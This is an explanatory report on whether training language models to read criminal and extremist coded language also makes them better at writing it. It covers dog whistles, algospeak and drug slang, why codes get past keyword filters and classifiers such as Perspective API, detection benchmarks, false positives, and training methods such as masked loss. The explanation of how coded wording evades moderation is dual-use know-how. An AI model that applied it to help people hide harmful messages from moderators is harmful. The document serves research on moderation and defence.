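# Training language models to understand criminal and extremist code: does it also help people evade moderation?

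## Coded language, moderation and the dual-use question

Coded language is wording that seems harmless or obscure but has an intended meaning that a particular audience can understand. Drug sellers, people who exploit children and political extremists all use it. Online, they do so partly to get past moderation, in which platforms find and remove messages that break their rules. Platforms and police forces now want large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to interpret these messages. But these models also write, so training that improves their understanding of criminal and extremist codes may also make them better at producing such codes for people who want to hide what they mean.

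### Why groups speak in code

Secrecy is probably the oldest reason for coded language. A drug seller who suspects the police are listening needs a word for the goods that outsiders will overlook. "Snow" for cocaine is about a century old and appears in any large dictionary, so it no longer hides much. Most code words in drug dealing and trafficking replace an incriminating noun with an innocent one that everybody in the trade understands.

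A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. The main example in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) is "cosmopolitan", which most listeners take to mean "worldly" but some antisemites take to mean "Jewish". *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* follows the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, who hold that a speaker conveys both a message and a persona, which signals what kind of person is talking. Insiders notice both and use the persona to work out the hidden meaning, while everyone else misses the persona and takes the message literally. Because the word has this literal meaning, a politician who says "cosmopolitan" can deny having meant "Jewish".

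The same researchers collected 340 English-language dog whistles, mostly American, and sorted them into types, which matter for machines because they differ in how easily they can be decoded. Some expressions for a target group draw on a stereotype, as "cosmopolitan" does, and a reader who knows the stereotype has a fair chance of guessing the meaning. Others are linked to the group arbitrarily or only by sound, so a reader has to see them in use or have them explained. Another type, such as a symbol or an in-joke, names nothing and only tells fellow members that the speaker is one of them.

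That last class suggests another motive, belonging. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), a summary of research by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe, looks at the comments under a single TikTok video about Elon Musk's speech at the January 2025 US presidential inauguration. The video had drawn about 131,000 comments. The researchers found far-right codes made of emoji, numbers and symbols, and users explaining to newcomers how to use them correctly. One very popular video cannot show how common this is. It does show a difficulty for the groups, because a movement that wants recruits has to teach them its code, and moderators can learn it too if the teaching is public.

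Algospeak is altered wording that its writers expect people to understand and automated moderation to miss. "Unalive", for "kill" or "suicide", spread on TikTok in the early 2020s, and most researchers of online language now know it. Many people use it to discuss grief or the news because they fear a filter will bury the post, so using algospeak doesn't prove bad intent. Algospeak is meant for all human readers, unlike other kinds of coded language such as dog whistles, which are meant for a few listeners among many.

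A coded term can be both a dog whistle and algospeak. In 2016, white supremacists on the message board 4chan began what they called Operation Google, replacing slurs with the names of technology companies and products. The substitutes were meant to be understood by insiders and to get past automated moderation.

Codes also become less useful once they are exposed. Advertising for George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed rape while on furlough, and critics soon called the appeal racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked which members of Congress used Horton's name. In 1988 they were on average extremely conservative, but the average soon moved towards the liberals, and the name no longer worked as a dog whistle. Exposure gives a group a reason to find a new code, so any list of codes starts to go out of date as soon as it is published.

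### Where codes defeat moderation

A detector is any system, including a language model, that decides whether a message breaks a rule. Large platforms often use several in sequence, starting with the cheapest to run.

The cheapest moderation method is a keyword list. Software compares each message with a list of forbidden words and blocks or flags the matches. An altered spelling gets through if it is not on the list. Adding a word helps only if it has no innocent use. A platform that blocked "snow", for example, would also block messages about skiing. The Operation Google codes relied on this by using the names of technology companies, which no large platform can block.

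The next step is a classifier, a statistical model trained on thousands of messages that people have marked as acceptable or not. It gives each new message a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the platform sets the thresholds above which it removes a message or sends it on for a closer look. A classifier can handle some misspelling and some context, but it learns what abusive text usually looks like, and coded abuse looks different. Mendelsohn and colleagues took hateful sentences, replaced the ordinary names of the target groups with dog whistles, and ran both versions through Perspective API, a toxicity scorer then in commercial use. The coded versions consistently received much lower toxicity scores, although an insider would have read the same hatred in them.

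When the classifier can't label a message with confidence, the platform can give a language model the message, some of the surrounding conversation and the written rule, and ask whether the message breaks the rule. The model may recognize the code from its training text or infer the meaning from the conversation. It can fail if the code is newer than its training text, or if the messages that would clarify the meaning were sent elsewhere. Its accuracy also varies considerably with the code and with how the platform words the question.

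The last stage is a human reviewer, who can look up a term or ask a specialist. Reviewers are few and slow compared with the flow of messages, and most are outsiders to the groups they police. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that researchers outside an in-group may not know that a given dog whistle exists, and the same is surely true of reviewers. The order of the stages is a larger problem, because a message that the keyword list and the classifier both pass as harmless may never reach the language model or the reviewer, however good those two are. Codes often defeat moderation at these early, cheaper stages, which is one reason to want a model that understands coded language and is cheap enough to use there.

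### How one model both judges and writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage of training, its developer feeds it huge amounts of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training minimises the sum

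L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over all positions t. This is next-token prediction. Nobody tells the model what "snow" means. But a post in which "snow" comes with a price per gram continues differently from one in which it comes with a forecast, and a model that predicts both posts well has to treat the two uses differently.

The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers or, for moderation, messages with correct verdicts. To classify a message, the model receives the rule and the message, and the platform's software compares the probabilities the model gives to "allowed" and "violation" as the next token. To write a message, the software picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step many times. Both tasks use next-token prediction and the same parameters.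 A developer can replace the model's last layer with one that returns only a score, but this changes the output and leaves most of what the model has learned in place.

Training a model to understand coded language does not necessarily make it better at writing it. Fine-tuning on verdicts rewards the model only for its verdicts, so it gets no direct practice at composing the messages it judges. Further next-token training on raw criminal chats does give it that practice, because it learns to continue the chats word by word as the offenders did. The effect therefore depends largely on which data a developer uses and what the developer rewards the model for.

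### A police prototype in Australia

There is demand for tools that can read coded language, including from the Australian Federal Police (AFP), the national force. The AFP had been presenting its use of AI alongside Microsoft for some time, for example at Microsoft's *AI Sydney Tour* (2024). On 29 October 2025, its new commissioner, Krissy Barrett, announced that AFP staff were working with the company on a tool for reading young people's slang. According to Barrett (2025), in *National Press Club address by AFP Commissioner Krissy Barrett*, the prototype will interpret emoji and the slang of Generations Z and Alpha (roughly, people born since the late 1990s) in group chats and encrypted messages, to help officers spot what she called sadistic online exploitation.

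The tool is aimed at loose online networks whose members groom victims, mostly pre-teen and teenage girls, and force them to hurt themselves, their siblings or their pets. New members often have to supply material showing such harm to get in. The AFP had identified 59 alleged offenders in Australia, and Barrett reported three arrests there and nine abroad. The tool was meant to help officers work faster and reach children earlier. A program that interprets messages does not decrypt them, so officers would still need to obtain the text, for instance from a seized phone or from somebody inside the chat.

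As of late 2026, the sources cited here do not show whether the slang reader is in service, still in testing or abandoned, and they give no figures for its accuracy. DW's *Australia trials AI to decode Gen Z slang in predator cases* (2025) described police as already testing the software, whereas Barrett had spoken only of developing a prototype. The Nightly's *Australia Federal Police commissioner Krissy Barrett reveals how agency is using AI* reported her saying that the force had other AI work with industry and academia that she could not yet discuss. In an April 2026 speech to an industry association, *AFP Commissioner Krissy Barrett address*, she asked technology companies for help against online grooming but did not mention the prototype. The force's June 2026 announcement of talks with its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries, Australia's closest intelligence partners, did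 not mention it either. The AFP's public statement on AI, whose changes a monitoring site records in APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026), mentions limited use of a large language model and requires a person to review machine output before officers act on it. It also says that the force will not publish detailed uses, to protect sensitive capabilities.

Demand for these systems has grown. In May 2026 the Australian government announced A$74 million for a Counter-Terrorism Online Centre, part of it for a dedicated AI capacity. Issa (2026), in *Behind Australia’s AI push is greater surveillance*, objects that such systems expand the state's power to watch its citizens, and that a vague legal definition of promoting hatred could expose legitimate dissent to this surveillance. The objection is especially strong for coded language, because a system that looks for hidden meanings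 will sometimes find them where there are none, as in teenage slang, most of which has no criminal or extremist meaning.

### Dual use, and three abilities to keep apart

A tool or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones. The term is common in biology and in export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military uses. In one well-known case, drug-discovery researchers changed a program for avoiding toxic molecules so that it searched for them. A detector of coded language could be dual-use even if it never wrote a sentence, because people trying to evade moderation can learn from its verdicts which wordings pass.

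Police see AI as both a threat and a tool. The Australian Federal Police's *Five Eyes Law Enforcement Group to target serious online harms* (2026) quotes Barrett as worrying that AI is "lowering the skills required to actively target victims online". In the same release, she offers industry a large stock of chat logs in which offenders groomed children, to help build detection tools. Those logs could teach a model to recognise grooming, but using them for plain next-token prediction would also train the model to continue them. Barrett also imagines bots on gaming platforms that monitor suspicious conversations and seek additional information for the police. If such a bot had to question a suspect without standing out, it would need to write in the suspect's idiom as well as understand it, so there may be legitimate demand for models that can do both.

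The question of whether learning to read coded language also makes a model better at writing it involves three abilities. Decoding is working out what a coded expression means in context. Reuse is producing new text that uses existing codes correctly. Coining is inventing a new code.

A model can decode an expression it hasn't seen before if the surrounding sentence gives enough context. A price per gram, for example, suggests that "snow" is a drug. Decoding an expression is weak evidence that the model can use it, because use requires starting from the meaning, finding the right word and getting the tone right. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested a similar pair of tasks separately, checking whether the language model GPT-3 could explain the dog whistles they gave it and whether it could come up with dog whistles itself.

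Coining a new code is even further removed from understanding existing ones, because the intended readers must be able to recover the meaning while the detector must not. "Unalive" needed no teaching, since anyone can guess what it means. The arbitrary substitutions of Operation Google worked only because many people adopted them together, which a model can't bring about just by printing a word. Testing whether a model can produce new wordings that a detector misses therefore covers only half of the task. The other half, getting the intended readers to understand them, depends on people. A poor score at decoding wouldn't be much reassurance either, because swapping words at random requires no knowledge of existing codes, and a group that already has a private channel can agree on the meanings there.

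## How language models read coded language

A language model can gain the ability to read coded language in several ways. Its developer may have pretrained it on text in which people used or explained the codes, or somebody may have trained it further on a group's posts or on labelled messages. In both cases the knowledge is stored in the model's weights (its parameters), so everybody with a copy of the model has it too. Alternatively, whoever runs the model can add help to the prompt, such as a glossary, some sample posts or a general description of how people build codes. That help is kept in a file outside the model, and its owner can update it, restrict access to it or delete it. How much anyone can later restrict the ability therefore depends heavily on whether it comes from the weights or the prompt.

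Researchers score a detector mainly by precision, the share of flagged items that really are coded, and recall, the share of coded items that it flags. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but usually very low precision.

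### Knowledge from pretraining

In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what the dog whistles in their glossary meant, without showing it any posts that used them. They phrased the question in 12 ways, and the lead author read all 5,760 answers. For 80.3% of the dog whistles, at least one answer was right. With the simplest phrasing, GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of answers. The share rose to 54.3% when the prompt also defined "dog whistle" and asked what the expression "secretly" means. Neither addition revealed the expression's meaning, so that knowledge must already have been in the model's weights, and the prompt's wording determined whether GPT-3 produced it. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

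GPT-3's knowledge was patchy. It gave the covert meaning in 56.0% of answers about expressions from mainstream politics but in only 29.4% of answers about expressions from the internet. The gap widened when the researchers asked it to list dog whistles itself. It came up with 153 of the 340 in the glossary, including 69.4% of the political ones and 12.9% of the online ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had read extremist posts, or else articles that expose dog whistles, but they could not tell which. (Developers often remove toxic text before pretraining, which may cost a model some of this knowledge.)

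More recent models can decode old drug slang in real posts without a glossary. "Smack" has meant heroin for decades, but searching social media for the word returns mostly unrelated posts: of 5,895 tweets from September 2022 that contained it, only 28, or 0.5%, were about opioids. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models whether each of these tweets referred to opioid use. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and raised five false alarms, all on tweets the human reader had marked "unsure". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 but raised 45 false alarms.

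The same researchers also tested the models on tweets that they had not filtered by keyword. The models found between 69% and 97% of the opioid tweets, while six published lists of drug terms found between 5% and 39%. Word lists are still useful, since four of the six had higher precision than any of the models.

### Further training on a group's own language

Some groups use language that a general model has rarely seen. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. They trained a small multilingual model, already adapted to social media, to predict words hidden in these posts. They then fine-tuned it to grade how urgently a post required intervention, using labelled examples from a separate collection of radical content, most of it jihadist or far-right.

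Training on the Incels posts raised the model's average F1 on this task from 64.6% to 68.1%. Training on Stormfront alone lowered it slightly, to 63.8%, and training on both gave 66.7%. On a second task, grading how radical a post was, every mix of forum posts added between three and four points. Oddly, incel posts helped the model grade jihadist texts. Perhaps the model learned general patterns in how extremists write more than it learned vocabulary, though the experiment can't separate the two.

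A language model stores what it has learned about coded language in its weights, and nobody can delete a single entry from them as one could from a glossary. That knowledge also goes out of date. Ordinary words can acquire hateful meanings while keeping their harmless ones, as "snowflake" did, and a model that finished training before the change has learned only the harmless meaning. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15% of their F1 score on text written long before or after their training data. The owner can retrain the model, but this takes new labelled examples, and somebody has to recognise the new code to label them.

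### Glossaries and sample posts in the prompt

Language models interpret a coded term more easily when the prompt includes its meaning. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) first tested several models without this help. They gave each model a definition of "dog whistle" and a sentence, and asked whether the sentence contained one and what it meant. The best, an early Gemini model that had seen a few worked examples, correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present in 86.7% of cases but correctly identified its meaning in only 73.5%. Crowdworkers, who chose from a list of options, scored 66.8% and 47.3%.

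In the easier version, the prompt named the dog whistle, explained its coded meaning and supplied about ten sentences containing the expression. The model only had to separate the coded uses from the ordinary ones. Kruk and colleagues put each question to GPT-4 several times and kept only the answers that were the same every time. This missed some coded uses but raised precision to 96.2%. They then ran the method on about 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a term from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. This produced 16,550 examples of coded use, the largest such collection at the time.

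In a hand check of 400 of these examples, 85.3% were correct, noticeably fewer than expected from the test. Some of the errors occurred because the writer had used the expression with a different coded meaning from the one in the glossary. Counting those as correct raises the figure to 89.4%.

Language models can often work out what a coded term means from posts that use it. De Kock and colleagues asked an open-weights model, Meta's Llama 3.3, to define slang from two forums, Incels and Stormfront, and experts marked its answers. Given only the word and a definition of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With ten posts that used the word and fuller instructions, including the forum's name and ideology, it defined 90.3% correctly. With ten posts, it defined 73.5% of the Stormfront terms correctly, probably because that forum's members rely more on acronyms and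 symbols whose meaning can't be inferred from context. Posts can also mislead. For one term, all ten posts used the word literally, so the model could not infer the coded meaning. When the task was to decide whether a word belonged to the group's language, adding posts raised recall but lowered precision for most models, perhaps because being told that a post came from an extremist forum made them more likely to label any word in it as in-group language.

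Including a long glossary in the prompt can cause problems. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on Reddit, compared prompts containing a single term and its definition with prompts containing a community's whole glossary. The length of the prompt and the instructions for the answer appeared to limit performance more than the difficulty of working out what a word meant. An operator can avoid this by using retrieval, in which software searches a database for the few entries or posts relevant to the message and adds only those to the prompt.

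Glossaries, databases and sample posts don't change a model's weights, so an operator who withdraws them leaves the model with only what it learned in training. But any capable model can work out a word's meaning from ten posts through ordinary reading comprehension, so someone who can read the forum doesn't need the glossary.

### A description of how codes are built

A glossary covers only the codes that somebody has written down. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tried giving models a taxonomy of the ways people disguise meaning. It classifies these only by how a reader gets from what is written to what is meant, regardless of the message's topic or the writer's reason for hiding it. Its 11 classes, which divide into 33 finer types, are altered spelling, sound-alikes, abbreviation, ciphers, new meanings for existing words or signs, newly formed words,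 nicknames for people and organisations, roundabout description, metaphor and association (such as "snow" for cocaine), emoji and other symbols, and switches of language or script.

The test used 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a smaller social network, all in English and written between October 2025 and May 2026. Part of the sample was random, and the rest contained words that often occur in coded posts. Two trained annotators marked each coded expression before assigning it to a class, so that the taxonomy would not influence what they counted as code. They agreed well and found at least one coded expression in 44.8% of the posts.

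GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 then judged every post under six prompts. One had no taxonomy, four contained older taxonomies by other researchers, and one contained the new taxonomy. All six included the same four worked examples. The models had to identify whether the post contained coded language and mark the span, meaning the exact words or symbols that carried it. Each cell below gives the score without a taxonomy and then with the new one.

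| Model | Accuracy on posts | Span precision | Span recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 → 0.843 | 0.791 → 0.707 | 0.483 → 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 → 0.832 | 0.746 → 0.720 | 0.618 → 0.660 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.798 → 0.828 | 0.683 → 0.713 | 0.534 → 0.589 |

Firoozfar and colleagues' taxonomy helped GPT-5.4 most. With it, the model found many more of the coded expressions, but a larger share of what it marked was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the same way, but less, while DeepSeek V4 found more of the expressions and was wrong less often about what it marked. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with two of the older taxonomies than with none. Firoozfar and colleagues attribute this to coverage, and removing any one class from their taxonomy did lower GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points.

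The new taxonomy's advantage varied by platform and class. Compared with the best of the other prompts, it raised GPT-5.4's average F1 by 12.1 points on Bluesky but by only 0.8 on TikTok. The largest gain by class was for ciphers, where GPT-5.4 caught 95% of the posts with the taxonomy and 59% without it. That result is based on 63 posts, in a class the researchers defined themselves.

The researchers also tested four simpler systems that work more like keyword matching. Two were classifiers that learned from labelled posts which words or strings of letters tend to go with coded language. The researchers tested these only on posts whose source keywords had not been used in training, and their accuracy was about 0.68. The other two systems looked for words that resembled known codes or clustered with other words, and their accuracy was 0.515 and 0.586. Answering "not coded" every time would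 have scored 0.552.

The Chinese test covered complaints that Chinese-speaking customers of American businesses sometimes hide in friendly-looking Google Maps reviews. "Newspaper eat", for example, makes no sense in English, but its Chinese equivalent sounds like "not tasty" said quickly. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 900 such reviews and tested five models, which detected them with F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.78. Firoozfar and colleagues took 800 reviews from this collection, about half of them coded, and applied their own taxonomy without adapting it to Chinese. Accuracy rose from 0.583 to 0.700 for GPT-5.4, from 0.719 to 0.807 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.549 to 0.629 for DeepSeek V4.

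So the taxonomy is at least partly useful in another language, but even with it, GPT-5.4 marked only 36% of the coded expressions in the Chinese reviews. A taxonomy can list sound-alikes as a type of code, but recognizing them requires information about pronunciation, which is in the model's weights. In English, too, the models rely on what is in their weights, and all three did far better without a taxonomy than the simpler systems did. Withholding the taxonomy would therefore remove only a small part of what these models can do.

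### Codes that appear after training

A language model won't have learned a new code in training, and a glossary won't list it until somebody notices it, so the model has to infer the meaning from context. Carpenter and colleagues tested how well four models could do this. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 on other subjects, and replaced the ambiguous word in each with the name of a Pokémon. Across the four models, precision averaged 0.981 and recall 0.587. When the models flagged a tweet they were almost always right, but they missed about four in ten of the opioid tweets.

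Real new codes may well be harder to interpret than the Pokémon names, because the rest of each tweet was unchanged and a Pokémon stands out in a sentence about withdrawal. A group that uses an everyday word in short messages gives the model fewer clues. Firoozfar and colleagues' results also suggest this, since GPT-5.4's recall with the taxonomy was lowest, at 71%, for posts that used an existing word or sign with a new meaning. Such a word contains no clue to what it now means. A taxonomy should help more with new codes that recombine familiar techniques. About 15% of the coded expressions in the English sample combined two or more classes.

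Searching a large body of posts for unknown codes is harder still. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several systems could find the other dog whistles in a collection of posts when given a few known ones. A standard method, which looks for words that appear in similar contexts to the known ones, reached an F-score of only 5.9% on a Reddit collection in which every post contained a dog whistle, and 2.5% on a more realistic set of tweets. (This F-score gives precision extra weight, to save human reviewers work.) The paper's own system finds the posts most similar to those with known dog whistles, then uses a language model or a simpler filter to pick out candidates. It improved on earlier methods by between 2 and 20 points, depending on the collection. It is useful to an analyst with time to check the candidates, but far from reliable enough to use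 without human review.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that a model helps even when it only partly succeeds. If it catches a few uses of a new term, a researcher can notice the term, add it to a list and search for the rest. Until then, the code still works for the group using it.

### What false positives cost

A false positive is a harmless message that a detector flags. Because coded messages are rare, a detector with even a low false positive rate flags many harmless messages. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews by hand and found coded language in 19 of them, or 0.35%.

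Suppose, more generously, that one post in 100 is coded. In the English test, GPT-5.4 with the taxonomy flagged 77.2% of the coded posts and 10.0% of the others. At those rates, out of every 10,000 posts it would flag 77 that were coded and 990 that were not. Without the taxonomy, it would flag 60 and about 660. The taxonomy would therefore catch 17 more coded posts but add about 330 false alarms. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many posts with suspicious-looking words, but false alarms would still outnumber correct flags. The researchers recommend using the taxonomy for a first screening that leads to further review, and warn against acting on its results automatically.

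Flagging a post can be unfair even when the post does contain coded language. The taxonomy is used to find coded language, much of which, such as "unalive" in a post about grief, breaks no rule. Firoozfar and colleagues note that vulnerable users also disguise words to protect themselves. A platform that removed every coded post would silence these users as well as the drug sellers.

Dialect causes a different kind of mistake, because an unfamiliar regional word can look like a disguised one to an outsider. The two annotators of the Chinese reviews agreed almost perfectly on which reviews were coded, but their disagreements were often about whether a spelling was deliberate code or ordinary dialect. They first took one Beijing expression for code and later decided it was ordinary local speech. Since careful readers of the language can make this mistake, a model that has seen little of the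 dialect is likely to make it too.

Some coded words are also part of the everyday speech of the people moderation should protect. Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary includes "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites use to signal to each other, and an expression from African American English that racists use in a similar way. A detector that learns these as hateful will flag Jewish and Black users for speaking normally. Reclaimed slurs, which their targets now use among themselves, raise the same problem. In each case the meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, which a model usually can't determine from a single message. A platform that collected its users' ethnicity or sexuality to settle the question would create a new danger for them.

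People who criticize a coded term also have to mention it, and a model can mistake their criticism for coded use. The vast majority of the errors that remained in Kruk and colleagues' collection were cases in which the speaker referred to the coded meaning without intending to attack anyone. In a 2001 example, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned Congress that Muslims abroad feared a war against Islam. GPT-4 classed her use of "terrorist" as a dog whistle, although she evoked the prejudice to object to it. Models could make the same mistake with journalists, teachers and victims who describe what somebody said to them.

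Researchers often fail to measure whom these errors affect. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate-speech detection from 2017 to 2025, only 35.7% of which fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Errors in police work can have worse consequences than a wrongly deleted post. Carpenter and colleagues, whose models did well on drug slang, support using such models to follow overdose trends across a population but strongly oppose using them to profile or prosecute individuals. They argue that no model can establish from a post that its author takes opioids, because what people write online may be untrue.

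## Whether training can teach reading without writing

Training a model to predict the next token in criminal chats helps it understand them, but also gives it practice at writing them. For example, an old drug post that calls cocaine "snow" teaches the model both what the word means and when to use it.

The two lessons come from different parts of the training calculation, though. The model predicts each token in a passage, then uses it as context for the tokens that follow. Predicting "snow" after "selling" teaches the model when a dealer would use the word. Predicting "gram" a few words after "snow" teaches it what the word means there, because a model that took "snow" for weather would predict badly. The standard loss always trains both. In principle, a developer could train a model to understand such words without training it to write them, and researchers have tried this with toxic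 text and with invented names.

### Filtering the training text

Developers more often remove risky text before training starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed sexually explicit material from a new model's pretraining text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how such filters affect a model's reading and writing.

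They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. For some versions they removed every page that Perspective API, the toxicity scorer, rated above a threshold. For others they filtered pages with a quality classifier, which favours text that resembles Wikipedia and books. To test reading, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and had it identify offensive or hateful text in four test sets. To test writing, they gave each model openings, many of them likely to draw out toxic text, and scored the results with Perspective API. The table shows the average change compared with a model trained on the unfiltered pages.

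| Pages removed from C4 | Pages kept | Recognising toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Lowest quality | 45.6% | +1.8% | +9.6% |
| Highest quality | 73.3% | −0.9% | +9.7% |

Toxicity filtering lowered models' ability to recognise toxic text, but it lowered their ability to write it far more. Fine-tuning probably explains part of the difference, since it gave every model practice at recognising toxic text just before the test. A platform would build a detector the same way, so the small average loss in recognition is fairly realistic. The loss was larger on a test set of posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors, where the strictest filter cut the score from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen,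 a set of machine-written statements about minorities, the score only fell from 91.1 to 90.2. Filtering therefore did the most damage on text designed to evade detection, which is the kind a model most needs to handle if it is to read coded language.

In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, removing low-quality pages from the training data made the models better at recognizing toxic text but also made their output more toxic. According to one caption in the paper, recognition fell, but the scores rose at three of the four filtering thresholds. Removing the highest-quality pages made the model slightly worse at recognizing toxic text and also made its output more toxic. Recognition and toxic output can therefore move in opposite directions, although in this case both changes were undesirable. The researchers trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

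Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and added toxic text. They trained versions of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0 to 25% of the total. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it recognised toxic statements in ToxiGen. Its own writing also became more toxic, at least until 4chan made up 20% of the training data. On ToxiGen prompts, the average toxicity score was 41.4 out of 100 for the model trained on clean text and 49.5 for the one trained with 10% 4chan.

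The order reversed once the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. When instructed to be respectful, the clean model scored 32.1 and the 10% model 29.1. The gap was much larger with steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Weak steering brought the clean model down to 36.3 and the 10% model to 16.3. Strong steering brought them to 19.8 and 2.6, but made the 10% model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Beyond 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, but were still less toxic than the clean one.

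Li and colleagues explain this by the way a model stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to store them along overlapping directions in its activations. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a concept's direction, a vector of length 1. In a toy model, entanglement fell as a rare concept became more common in the training data. A model that has read little toxic text may therefore store toxicity close to unrelated concepts, and steering it away from one disturbs the others. With more toxic text, the direction is easier to find and to push against.

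For a platform that runs its own moderation model, this is a reason to keep offensive text in the training data. But the benefit depends on applying the steering every time the model writes, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave it off and get the model that scored 49.5. Li and colleagues also tested an older method that puts a toxicity label on each post in the training text and later prompts the model with the label for harmless posts. This method beat weak steering of the clean model on ToxiGen, but it also teaches the model what follows the label for toxic posts.

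Both experiments used Perspective API to score what the models wrote, and Longpre and colleagues also used it to choose which pages to remove. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that Perspective API gives hateful sentences much lower scores when they use dog whistles. The filters therefore probably left a lot of coded hate in the training text, and if any model got better at writing it, the scores would hardly have changed.

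### Training on what follows a risky word

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to separate the two lessons directly. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), starts with a classifier that marks every token in the training text as risky or not. Training then minimises

L = −Σ [ rₜ f(xₜ) + (1 − rₜ) log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

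where rₜ is 1 for a risky token and 0 for any other. For ordinary tokens this is the standard loss. For risky tokens the developer chooses a function f that doesn't reward the model for predicting them.

The masked version sets f to 0. A risky token then adds nothing to the loss, and the model gets no practice at producing it. The unlikelihood version sets

f(xₜ) = log(1 − p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

which adds a penalty that grows as the model gives the risky token a higher probability. In both versions the risky token stays in the text, so the model can still use it to predict the ordinary tokens that come after. In the drug post, a developer would mark "snow" as risky and keep the standard loss on "gram".

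Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, whose original pretraining text had passed through a strict toxicity filter. Starting from a copy of the model saved near the end of pretraining, they repeated the last 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens. They replaced some of the original documents with about 212 million tokens from Reddit threads that the filter would have rejected. A classifier scored each Reddit sentence, dividing the added text into 97 million non-toxic tokens, 81 million possibly toxic tokens and 34 million definitely toxic tokens. The masked version ignored the loss on the possibly toxic and definitely toxic tokens. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalising both had slightly damaged the model.

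The researchers measured writing by giving each model 2,000 prompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective API. They measured reading with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probe on 8,000 online comments to tell toxic from harmless ones and tested it on 2,000 others. A good probe score means the activations contain information about whether a comment is toxic, in a form that is easy to extract.

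The model that trained on all the Reddit text with the standard loss wrote the most toxic text. The original OLMo wrote the least and had the worst probe score. Both SLUNG models had better probe scores than the standard-loss model, and their writing was less toxic. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve the probe score, so the gain must have come from the toxic ones. The SLUNG models kept their advantage after the researchers fine-tuned every model to follow instructions. In shorter runs with up to 320 million tokens of toxic text, the masked version kept getting better at reading, and its writing became more toxic much more slowly than under the standard loss. The unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the other models trained on Reddit.

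The other experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to coded language, because the words marked as risky were harmless in themselves and stood for something particular. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short answers about invented authors, marking only the authors' names as risky, and then asked the model questions about those authors. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was fully correct, or at least contained a correct fact that wasn't in the question.

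| Training | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OLMo 1B) | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Standard loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

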